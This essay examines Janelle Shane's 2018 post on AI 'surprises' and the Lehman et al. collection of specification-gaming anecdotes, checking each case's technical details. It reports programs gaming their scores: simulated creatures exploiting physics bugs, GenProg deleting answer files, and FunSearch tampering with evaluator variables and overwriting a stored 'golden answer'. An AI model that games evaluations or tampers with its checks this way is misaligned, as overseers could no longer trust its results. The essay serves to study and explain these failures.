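# Janelle Shane's "When algorithms surprise us" and its examples of specification gaming

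## How laboratory stories became a paper and then a blog post, up to April 2018

"When algorithms surprise us" is a short essay that Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who also writes about artificial intelligence, published on her blog AI Weirdness on 13 April 2018. Shane retells eleven cases in which a computer program reached the goal its programmers had set, but in a way none of them wanted. Simulated robots meant to travel fast grew into tall towers and fell over. A program meant to sort a list of numbers deleted the list. Ten of the eleven cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, more than fifty authors in all (the Lehman paper). All eleven also appear on a public list of such cases that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, started that spring.

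Shane begins by contrasting ordinary programming, in which a person tells the computer exactly what to do, with machine learning, in which the person only poses the problem and the algorithm works out a solution by trial and error. A program can therefore look successful while solving a different problem from the one its maker intended. Her first example is an image recogniser meant to spot sheep. It had learned to spot grass instead, and kept labelling empty green fields as sheep.

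Shane draws a practical moral that machine learning will probably find an easier route to the stated goal if one exists, so programmers have to check that the program is solving the problem they meant. She ends with a joke about whether a program might solve its problem by killing all humans. That is very hard, so if baking a delicious cake also works and is easier, the program will bake the cake. The joke's argument is weaker than the rest of the post because it makes difficulty the only safeguard, and difficulty depends on how capable the program is.

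Shane does not do research in this field. A biography, IAPP's *Janelle Shane*, lists a degree in electrical engineering from Michigan State University, a master's in physics from St Andrews and a doctorate from the University of California San Diego. According to Scientific American, Shane began blogging about neural networks in 2016. In an interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane traces an interest in the subject to a 2002 lecture by Eric Goodman, a professor at Michigan State. Goodman described an algorithm that designed car bumpers in odd, organic shapes that crumpled well, though nobody was sure why. Another algorithm had searched for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, and it put all the atoms at a single point because nobody had ruled that out.

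The Lehman paper includes the same story, or a very similar one, and names the researcher involved as William Punch, also of Michigan State. Punch was helping physicists look for a new low-energy structure of carbon, and used their model of the forces between atoms to score the candidates. The best-scoring candidate had every atom in the same place. The physicists patched the model, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

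Stories passed on by lecture and conversation pick up errors when nobody writes them down. Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* (2019) contains a minor example. Shane recalls that early talk, then tells the story of an evolved camera or microscope design in which one lens was 50 feet thick. Lehman and colleagues give the thickness as over 20 metres (more than 65 feet), and the design they cite came out in 2008, six years after Goodman's lecture.

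### How selection finds a loophole

Most of the post's cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which Shane counts as machine learning. An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions using a population of candidates, such as plans for a robot's body or the text of programs. The computer copies the candidates, makes small random changes to the copies, and runs and scores each one. It then drops the low scorers and repeats the process with the high scorers, sometimes for thousands of generations.

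The fitness function is the formula that scores candidates, and it is the main place where the researcher specifies what they want. Lehman and colleagues suggest that for a robot that should walk steadily, an intuitive choice is the distance it covers before it falls. Let *f* be a candidate's score and *v* its real worth to the researcher. The computer selects which candidates to copy by *f* alone. As long as *f* and *v* rise and fall together, nobody notices the difference. But when a random change produces a candidate with a high *f* and no real worth, that candidate leaves the most descendants.

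In one experiment in the Lehman paper, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn, within a single lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The team reassigned the roles at random every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. Some networks scored very well with almost no connections, while ignoring most of their sensor input. They could do this because the experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by reversing whatever its last reward had been. The trick stopped working once the team shuffled the order. These networks contained almost nothing that could have held an intention to cheat. Random changes produced the shortcut, and it spread because high-scoring networks were copied.

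Shortcuts also tend to turn up early, because there are often many more ways to take one than to do the job properly. The paper's best evidence for this is a case where the result was welcome. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the behaviour of real two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution links each wheel to the light sensor on the opposite side, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers found that the settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part of it. Spinning was also the more robust method. The same reasoning applies to unwelcome shortcuts, since a tall body that falls over needs far less coordination than a body that walks.

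Reinforcement learning, the other method that matters in this literature, trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It typically adjusts one program, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds many, but its reward formula serves the same purpose as a fitness function and has the same weakness. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the standard definition of this shared fault: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Shane's post is about specification gaming, though it does not use the term.

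### The making of the Lehman paper

The idea for a collection went back more than a decade. Lehman and colleagues credit it to a suggestion by Elizabeth Ostrowski in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State, the university where Shane had heard Goodman. By then researchers in the field had long told each other such stories in research groups and at conferences, often as comic relief in talks. Few were published. When researchers find that a population has exploited a bug, they fix the bug, run the experiment again, and report the second run. Surprise is also subjective, and journals have little room for it.

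The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received about 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They wanted accounts from the people who had run the experiments, which are more reliable than hearsay. Lehman and colleagues explain in the journal version that everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, which is why the author list is so long. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. The number of separate groups with a story to tell makes that plausible, but the collection cannot show how common it is, because the organisers asked for surprising results and did not count the experiments that went as planned.

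They published mainly to persuade biologists to take digital evolution seriously, rather than to warn about the dangers of AI. They complain that biologists often dismiss the field as "only a simulation". Its practitioners answer with anecdotes, which would be more convincing if they were written down and checked. They also hoped to help colleagues who run into the same obstacles, and to interest animal and plant breeders, who face a similar problem. They note that the first rule of evolving proteins in the laboratory is that you get what you select for.

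The first version of "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", posted on 9 March 2018, sorts the anecdotes into four categories. The first is "selection gone wild": the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher believed it rewarded. The second, "unintended debugging", covers exploits of unknown faults in software or hardware. The third holds legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, such as a six-legged robot that walked without its feet touching the ground by turning over and going on its elbows. The last holds convergence with biology. Its best-known case is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Tom Ray built in 1990. Tierra had no fitness function. Its programs competed for computer time and memory, and parasites appeared among them, which were shorter because they ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying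 their own.

A fourth version followed in November 2019, and the journal *Artificial Life* printed the paper, with 32 anecdotes, in 2020. By then "selection gone wild" had become "misspecified fitness functions". The new name is more accurate, because selection worked as usual in these cases and the mistake was in the formula that a person had written. The first version had already noted that experimenters often overestimate how well their measure captures the quality they have in mind. It connected this with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, two observations from the social sciences that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to maximise it.

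To explain how an algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it, Lehman and colleagues cite a classic result of computer science, which they trace to Alan Turing, that the outcome of many programs can't be known without running them. The result is true but doesn't explain much here, because many of the loopholes in the collection are easy to see once someone has pointed them out, and no theorem prevented anyone from seeing them sooner. Their warning about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened, is more useful, and they ask readers to allow for it before judging the experimenters. In the journal version they add that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems fair as long as the surprise is treated as evidence of what the experimenters expected, and not of whether a more careful colleague would have foreseen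 the loophole.

The March 2018 text has no passage of explicit advice for practitioners; the authors added one in revision. But most of its stories about loopholes already included the fixes, and the authors concluded from them that a researcher usually has to refine a fitness function several times before it produces the desired result. Charles Ofria, for example, wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication so that he could study something else. His system tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than before. Replication rates levelled off for a time and then rose again, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria made the inputs random, like those of the main environment. Certain tasks sped up replication,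 and organisms now evolved to perform them only some of the time. A mutant that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, during the run, any organism that tried to outpace its ancestors. The authors say that experience helps, though even seasoned researchers still get comical results from a first run in a new simulation.

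The paper is addressed largely to biologists and covers AI safety in one paragraph of its discussion, near the end. That paragraph was already in the first version, so the connection to safety came from Lehman and colleagues, not from Krakovna or Shane. It links "selection gone wild" to the "nascent" field of AI safety, where researchers worry that a reward function that looks sensible may have perverse results when a system optimises it. Lehman and colleagues offer the anecdotes as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee the behaviour that an incentive will encourage, and digital evolution as a way to train intuitions about it. The later version keeps these claims nearly word for word, but drops "nascent" and names specific problems, among them reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a system trained or scored with a reward.

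### Five weeks in spring 2018

Krakovna announced the list under the title *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) on 2 April, a little over three weeks after the paper went online. The announcement opens with links to lists that other people had already made. In the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, these include the Lehman paper and an essay of 14 February 2018 by the programmer Alex Irpan on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Shane published her post on 13 April. In it, she credits the paper and also recommends the original references, but mentions no other collection.

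Shane took four of her eleven examples from the paper's "selection gone wild" category and six from "unintended debugging". The eleventh, about a program that learned to play the shooting game *Doom* inside its own imagined version of it, comes from elsewhere. She took nothing from the paper's other two categories, which contain a large share of its anecdotes. The choice suits a post about programs that solve the wrong problem, but readers who know the collection only through AI Weirdness see evolutionary algorithms mainly bending rules and miss the robot that walked on its elbows. Shane's headings also don't follow the paper's division between a badly chosen score and a faulty simulator. For instance, "Destructive problem-solving" includes two programs that exploited their tests and a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents' computers.

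## Simulated creatures that exploited their scores and their physics

Five of Shane's eleven examples are about simulated bodies that had to walk, jump or swim. For these five, the headings in AI Weirdness follow the paper's division between a badly chosen score and a faulty simulator. "Bending the rules to win" covers two sets of creatures that exploited the way the experimenter scored them. "Hacking the Matrix for superpowers" covers the other three examples, in which the score was sensible but the simulated physics contained a mistake.

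A simple way to tell the two faults apart is to imagine building the creature in the real world. A real tower would fall over just as the simulated one does and earn the same score, so the fault is in the score. A swimmer that gets its energy from a calculation error would barely move in real water, so the fault is in the simulator. The experimenter can fix a simulator by finding where it departs from the known laws of physics, but has no such reference for working out what a scoring formula left out.

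### Towers that fell over

The falling towers come from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures. Lehman and colleagues count these creatures among the most iconic products of digital evolution. Each was made of connected blocks and controlled by a small neural network, which read sensors in the limbs and set the turning force at each joint. Sims evolved the body and the network together, typically keeping the best fifth of 300 creatures in each generation.

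To evolve walking, Sims put each creature on simulated ground, with gravity and friction, for ten simulated seconds and scored its average ground velocity. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over.

The taller a creature is, the higher it can score by falling over. For example, a hypothetical uniform tower 10 metres tall has its centre 5 metres above the base, and toppling moves that centre 5 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.5 metres a second without taking a step. A 20-metre tower scores 1 metre a second. Every mutation that adds a little height therefore adds a little to the score, so evolution can favour taller creatures gradually. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving forwards for longer.

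Sims kept speed as the score but changed the start of the test. The simulator ran with friction and muscle forces switched off until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then began scoring. Without friction, the ground cannot push a falling body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down. A tower would be lying flat when scoring began, with no height left to fall from.

Some of the creatures that evolved under this rule had lizard-like gaits, and some moved like inchworms. Others wagged an appendage in the air and rocked themselves forwards. Sims used "walking" loosely, for any movement over land, and accepted the rockers as successes. So Sims judged for himself which tricks were acceptable, and the original formula did not include that distinction.

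Shane describes the goal and the exploit correctly but leaves out the fix. She also writes that the robot "assembled itself into a tall tower" and that some robots "learned" to somersault, which could suggest that a single machine improved during its test. Each creature's body was already complete when its ten-second test began, and the changes came between generations.

### Two scoring rules for jumping

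Peter Krčah, of Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work with a different simulator. In slides from a talk, *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), he compared ways of breeding robots on four tasks: walking, jumping, swimming and following a light. He fixed a winning score for each task and counted how many candidates the computer had to test before one reached it.

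According to Lehman and colleagues, the first jumping score was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If the small jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it starts at 7.5 centimetres and reaches 14.5. A uniform tower 29 centimetres tall gets the same score without moving, and a taller one scores higher.

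Shane describes this first rule differently, as the height of the tallest block. The paper went through several versions, so she may have been following an earlier wording. Krčah's slides do not define the jumping score, so they do not settle the question. The difference matters little, because both rules reward a tall body by measuring how high some part of the creature is instead of how far the creature has risen. More importantly, Shane writes that the robots simply "evolved to be very tall", whereas in the paper the towers were the exception. Most runs produced real, if modest, jumpers, which makes the flaw in the rule harder to notice than if every run had failed.

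Krčah then tried to close the loophole with a second rule, which scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block stayed where it was. But some of the creatures that evolved were extremely tall and had improved their jumps almost tenfold. Each had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As its body turned over, the foot, which was the part the simulator measured, swung up into the air.

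The score here is roughly the length of the pole. If the tenfold improvement is relative to the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, a pole of about 70 centimetres would be enough. Shane calls the move a "can-can" and describes a long skinny leg that the robot kicks high into the air. Her description covers the kick, but the leg went up mainly because the rest of the creature was falling. The energy came from the creature's height, as it did in Sims's towers.

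Sims had already used a better rule, which scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the somersault scores nothing, because the head is near the ground by the time the foot is in the air. Krčah's rule instead tracked a single block, chosen at the start, for the rest of the test. The two rules sound almost the same, and they give the same score to any creature that stays upright.

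Krčah discovered the somersault by watching the creatures after the numbers looked too good. If a comparison measured how quickly each breeding method reached a winning score, a somersaulting pole would count as an early success for the method that produced it, unless someone watched the pole move. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third rule.

### Twitching swimmers and the Euler method

Sims also evolved swimmers in a world without gravity, where water resisted every moving surface. He scored them on speed and gave more weight to the last part of the test, so that one good push at the start would not be enough. This score had no obvious flaw, but some creatures still reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

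The fault lay in how the simulator calculated the creatures' motion. A simulator cannot follow motion continuously, so it advances in short time steps. Sims's first version used the Euler method, the simplest way to do this, which treats the velocities and forces at the start of a step as constant until the step ends. Lehman and colleagues say that this worked well for typical motion but that errors could accumulate when parts moved fast.

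A weight on a spring shows why speed matters. The numbers here are an illustration and not Sims's own figures. Let *x* be the weight's position, *v* its velocity and *ω* its frequency in radians per second, and let each time step last *h* seconds. For a weight of one unit of mass, the energy is

*E* = ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²).

If nothing else acts on a real weight, this energy stays the same for ever. The Euler method calculates the next position and velocity as

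new *x* = *x* + *hv*
new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*.

Putting these into the energy formula, the terms that contain both *x* and *v* cancel, which leaves

new *E* = (1 + *h*²*ω*²) × *E*.

So the method creates energy at every step, and the gain grows with the square of the frequency. With a step of 0.1 seconds and a frequency of 1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, or about 1.1 over ten steps. With a frequency of 5, it grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, or about 9.3 over ten steps, which is less time than the weight needs for one full swing. In water, drag would easily absorb the small gain from slow paddling, but a fast twitch could gain more energy than drag removed. A lighter weight swings faster on the same spring, which may be why the creatures twitched small parts rather than large ones.

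Shane attributes the extra energy to small rounding errors in the calculation of forces, but the Euler error is a separate problem. Rounding errors arise because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. The Euler error would remain even with perfect arithmetic, because the factor of 1.25 comes from the algebra. Halving the time step also shows the difference. It doubles the number of calculations, and so the chances to round, yet the growth at a frequency of 5 over the same second falls from 9.3 to about 3.4.

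The slip is understandable. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures were bound to find any fault that let energy leak into a simulation, and he listed round-off errors as a possible cause. Shane is right that a tiny error became a usable source of energy once creatures evolved to exploit it repeatedly, and that is the point that matters most to a general reader.

By the time Sims published, the simulator used the more accurate Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step length to the estimated error. A close relative, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, would lose about 0.2 per cent of the energy over the ten fast steps in the example, so twitching would slightly reduce a creature's energy instead of adding to it.

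### Jumpers that clapped

In the same series of experiments, Sims's jumpers exploited a bug in the code that detects collisions and calculates their effects. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw its whole body into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to super-strong grasshoppers.

This cannot happen in the real world. When two parts of a body hit each other, they push with equal force in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel out. Only a push from something outside the body, such as the ground, can lift its centre of mass. The score was accurate because the creature really was high above the ground in the simulation, so rewriting the jumping rule as Krčah did would not have helped.

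Shane writes that the creatures shot upwards "every time" they crashed two body parts together. In the paper, the bug occurred only when corners touched in a particular way. Any single creature was therefore less likely to discover it, but a population of hundreds had many chances over many generations. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched the bug, though they don't describe how, and that the creatures then evolved other unexpected ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

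### Soft robots and the length of a time step

In Shane's remaining story, robots that could get into the floor were shot upwards. Shane adds in brackets that "they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible". This is the hardest of the creature stories to follow from the post alone.

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues began the line of work behind these robots in *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), an attempt to get beyond Sims's rigid blocks. They built each robot from up to 1,000 small cubes in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some cubes swelled and shrank by 20 per cent in a regular rhythm, like muscle. Others were passive, and either soft or stiff. The standard score was the distance between the robot's centre of mass at the start and after ten of these cycles. Each run bred a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

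Simulating soft bodies takes a lot of computing, so the simulator saved time by using the longest time step it could, based on an estimate of each robot's stability. Lehman and colleagues explain that it treated robots with more cells as less stable, so it gave them shorter steps and gave long steps to robots with few cells.

Because evolution could change the number of cells, this let it change the accuracy of the physics. Robots evolved with only a few cells, which made their time steps long. During a long step, the bottom cells could pass through the floor before the simulator next checked for a collision. The simulator then applied an upward force to push them out. The robots did this repeatedly, vibrating as they drifted quickly across the ground.

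"Manipulate time" is a fair but compressed description of what the robots did. Their small size lengthened the gap between the simulator's calculations without changing the speed of the simulated clock, and the floor was solid only when the simulator checked it.

To see why the upward push supplied free energy, suppose the simulator treats the floor as a stiff spring. A real foot has to do work to press into a spring, and gets back no more energy than it put in. A simulated foot can be above the floor at one time step and inside it at the next without meeting any resistance, so the spring pushes it out with energy the foot never supplied. For illustration, a foot moving at 1 metre a second can sink 1 millimetre into the floor during a time step of a thousandth of a second, and 1 centimetre during a step of a hundredth. The energy in a spring grows with the square of its compression, so a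 time step ten times as long can yield a hundred times as much free energy.

Sims's published simulator guarded against this by going back and shortening the time step whenever parts sank into each other or into the ground by more than a set tolerance. The soft-robot simulator chose its time step from the robot's size, and evolution found sizes for which that step was a bad choice.

The experimenters adjusted the calculation of the time step so that robots sank less far, raised the minimum size of a robot, and increased the damping on contact with the ground to absorb more energy. The first change addresses the cause. The minimum size is less precise because it also rules out small robots that might have moved without exploiting the physics.

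Watching the robots would not have been enough to identify the problem. In their 2013 experiments, Cheney and colleagues sorted the evolved robots by how they moved, and one of the ordinary types was the "Jitter" or "Bouncer", a long body that moves by bouncing its back section up and down. A bouncing robot can be a legitimate result or a product of bad collision handling, and telling which requires checking where its energy comes from. By contrast, the problem with Krčah's somersaulting poles was obvious to anyone who saw them.

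Similar faults persisted after Sims's home-made simulator. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a reconstruction of his work on standard PCs and warns of deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics engines that made such reconstructions possible. These faults matter more when somebody intends to build the winner, because a robot that moves by sinking into a simulated floor would lose its source of energy on a real one. Krčah's stated goal was to design real robots automatically, and Cheney and colleagues point out that an earlier design from their simulator had already been built as a physical soft robot, which worked inside a pressure chamber.

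## Programs that exploited games, number formats and tests

Sims's creatures could exploit only the simulated forces on their bodies. Shane's other six examples involve game players, control software and everyday code. The faults behind them are more familiar: a bug in a commercial game, opponents that ran out of memory, a number too large for the space reserved for it, and badly written tests.

### A million points in Q*bert

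*Q\*bert* is a 1982 arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours, and reaches the next level once all of them have changed. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used the Atari version and seven other games to test whether a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could match a newer, more specialised one. Each candidate was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers that chose joystick moves based on the latest screen images. Its fitness was its score in the game. In each round, the computer made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, had each one play, and averaged the best 50 to form the next network, giving higher scorers more weight.

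In the best of three training runs, the network finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the network scored close to a million points before time ran out. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the score display, which stops at 99,999, rolled over many times. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why the game behaves like this. Its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

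When the team ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, the trick failed in 22 runs, which scored low. The average was 263,242, roughly what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. The score near a million is therefore genuine, but it is a poor measure of how well the method plays *Q\*bert*.

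Shane describes a "very specific series of moves", which follows the Lehman paper's account and leaves out the failures. She may also have read about the bug elsewhere, since The Verge covered it in 2018. Nobody reports a fix, and the experiment may not have needed one. The benchmark counts points, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues present the exploit as one of their method's achievements. The exploit counts as specification gaming only if the points were supposed to measure skill at the game as people play it.

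The same method found another *Q\*bert* trick, which Shane leaves out. The player jumped off the pyramid with an enemy close behind, and the enemy followed and died. According to the original paper, the player loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life, and that this bug was already known. They may be correcting the original paper, but if the original is right, the game worked as designed and the player found a way to score points without ending up a life short.

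### Doom inside a learned copy of the game

Shane's one example from outside the Lehman paper is *Doom*, and she points readers to a playable "dream-version" of the game. This matches an interactive demo in the online edition of Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), so she probably found it there.

Ha and Schmidhuber wanted to know whether a program could learn a game without playing it. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a *Doom* scenario where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, based on the current numbers and the player's move. Together the networks made a rough copy of the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream. The player had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm tuned them entirely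 inside the dream. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute.

In early experiments the player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rounds. If a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that made it disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. As with the twitching swimmers, the score was sensible and the simulator was at fault, but here nobody had written the faulty rule. The prediction network had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and the search favoured players that reached them. The player also received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving it access to the game engine's memory.

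Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The prediction network gives a range of possible next images with a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the dream departs from the likeliest one. A trick that depends on the network responding in one exact way should work less often at a high temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber trained players at five settings and then tested them in the real game:

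| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play lasted 210 steps in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard averaged 820. The two players with nearly perfect dream scores did slightly worse than random play in the real game. In the top row, where the temperature is 0.10, the dream almost always follows its most likely prediction, so the monsters never fire whatever the player does, and the player learns nothing about dodging. This row is therefore not an example of the fireball trick. Choosing the temperature with the best dream score would have picked the worst player. The team had to go back to the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting, which is a serious limitation if the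 purpose of a learned simulator is to avoid using the real environment.

Shane covers all this accurately in one sentence, including the important qualification that the trick works only in the dream. She doesn't mention that the repaired player beat the leaderboard. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) was the first published collection to include the example. It is a sequel to the Lehman paper, and its 26 anecdotes come from machine learning more broadly. Its authors include Lehman, Clune and Krakovna.

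### Moves that crashed the opponents

The tic-tac-toe story is the least documented of the six. Lehman and colleagues say it happened in a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. For their final project, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. Most programs searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that used a method from earlier work on the board game Othello. The paper cites that earlier work but no account of the tournament. The story therefore seems to rest on participants' memories two decades later, although Miikkulainen is one of the paper's authors.

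The network had to be able to choose squares far apart, so its designer had it produce coordinates through an exponential function. If the output is *e* to the power *x*, an *x* of 5 gives about 148 and an *x* of 14 gives about 1.2 million, so small changes inside the network could move its choice a very long way. Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games because their opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

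An opponent that stored every square of a million-by-million board, using one byte for each, would need a terabyte of memory. A desktop computer of the time typically had a few dozen megabytes. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have avoided this problem. The distant move was legal, and the weakness was in the other students' programs and in a tournament rule that counted a crash as a loss. Lehman and colleagues do not report a fix.

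Shane writes that the programs played "remotely" and that the evolved one started winning all its games. The paper doesn't mention remote play and reports only "a lot of wins", which is more plausible because some opponents may have stored the board less wastefully. Her explanation of the crash is otherwise correct.

### A braking force that read as zero

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, so the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so the simulator seemed the likely cause.

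The simulator was miscalculating the force at the moment the hook caught the cable. Computers usually store each number in a fixed amount of space, and a result that doesn't fit can roll over, as the *Q\*bert* score display did. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, so it would record a force of 65,536 units as 0 and a force of 70,000 as 4,464. (Feldt's simulator may have used a different size.) Braking harder would worsen the score up to the limit and then suddenly make it excellent. A random candidate that braked extremely hard could exceed the limit without evolution first passing through the bad scores, which would explain why the perfect scores came so early.

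Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, which doesn't quite fit their description. Computers use floating-point formats for numbers with fractions, and in the standard version a result that is too large becomes "infinity", which would have earned a terrible score. Whole-number formats are the ones that roll over to zero. The simulator may have converted between the two formats, but Lehman and colleagues don't discuss this.

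On AI Weirdness, Shane writes that the force overflowed "the program's memory", which is closer to what happened to the five-in-a-row players. Feldt's program had enough memory, but one number was too big for the space set aside for it. Shane also says the goal was to apply a minimum force, though a plane that met almost no force would roll off the end of the deck. She jokes that the pilot would die but the score would be perfect, which is a fair description of what the controller would do on a real ship.

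The paper describes no repair to the simulator, but the failure was useful because software testers look for such exploits. Feldt went on to propose using evolution to find bugs and to work out what a piece of software should be required to do. Other researchers later counted this among the important early work in search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to software problems.

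### Passing tests without doing the job

The two remaining examples come from automated program repair, in which one program tries to fix bugs in another. GenProg does this by evolution. It makes altered versions of the faulty program, runs each against a set of human-written tests, and copies the versions that pass the most tests. Two of its creators, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, also co-wrote the Lehman paper.

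MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

The test did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Checking only part of this condition leaves other loopholes. For example, if the test requires only that the output be sorted and contain three numbers, then 1, 1, 1 passes for the input 3, 1, 2. The person who wrote the test probably never considered such answers, because a human programmer trying to fix a sorting routine would not offer them.

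In Shane's example of a sorting algorithm that "learned to delete the list", the learner was actually GenProg, which was repairing the sorting program. The repaired program returned an empty list, which doesn't necessarily mean it deleted the original. Shane's point about what the test failed to check still holds.

In another experiment, the score measured how close a program's output came to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that these programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the text files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its peers. This could easily happen if, for instance, the scoring code counted differences and treated a failed comparison as zero differences.

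Shane writes that the algorithm "found where the answers were stored" and wiped them in order to score perfectly, but the deletion required neither a search nor a purpose. Random edits to code produce many programs that do pointless or harmful things, and the computer runs each one to score it. Only one had to contain an instruction that happened to delete the right files. Selection doesn't explain the deletion either. The tall towers spread because they scored better than their rivals, but the program that deleted the files gained no advantage, since every program then received the same perfect score, whether it was good or bad.

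In a 2018 MetaFilter thread about the post, titled *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)*, one reader asked how a program could delete the answers at all. Another replied that keeping programs from interfering with each other takes special effort, because trust has always been the default in computing. Storing the answers where the candidate programs could not write to them would have prevented the deletion.

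In a GenProg project that Shane does not mention, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. Lehman and colleagues say that in all these cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, but they don't say how many attempts this took.

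### When a language model writes the changes

GenProg made its edits without using information about the code's purpose. Several newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but have a language model write the changes. A model trained on large amounts of code can produce in one step an edit that random changes would almost never reach, which helps it find both good programs and loopholes.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is the closest successor to GenProg among the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected. A language model writes and alters short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. Its best-known task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch contributed to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound. The researchers could read its programs, and a symmetry they noticed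 in one helped them narrow the search.

Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of FunSearch's attempts to cheat. Some programs altered their own inputs or the evaluator's global variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary ones, or sets of identical vectors that triggered an unusual case in the scoring. In one case, FunSearch found where in memory the evaluator stored the "golden answer" used for checking, and changed that memory to make the answer easier to match.

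This is very close to what Shane wrote about the deleted files, and her wording may be more accurate here. A language model can write code that looks for a stored answer, because it has learned from code that inspects memory. Novikov does not say how many programs FunSearch tried before one found the right address, or how the team repaired the evaluator. GenProg's history supports Novikov's suspicion that evolving programs is more prone to this problem than evolving more restricted kinds of object, because a program can interfere with the system that runs it.

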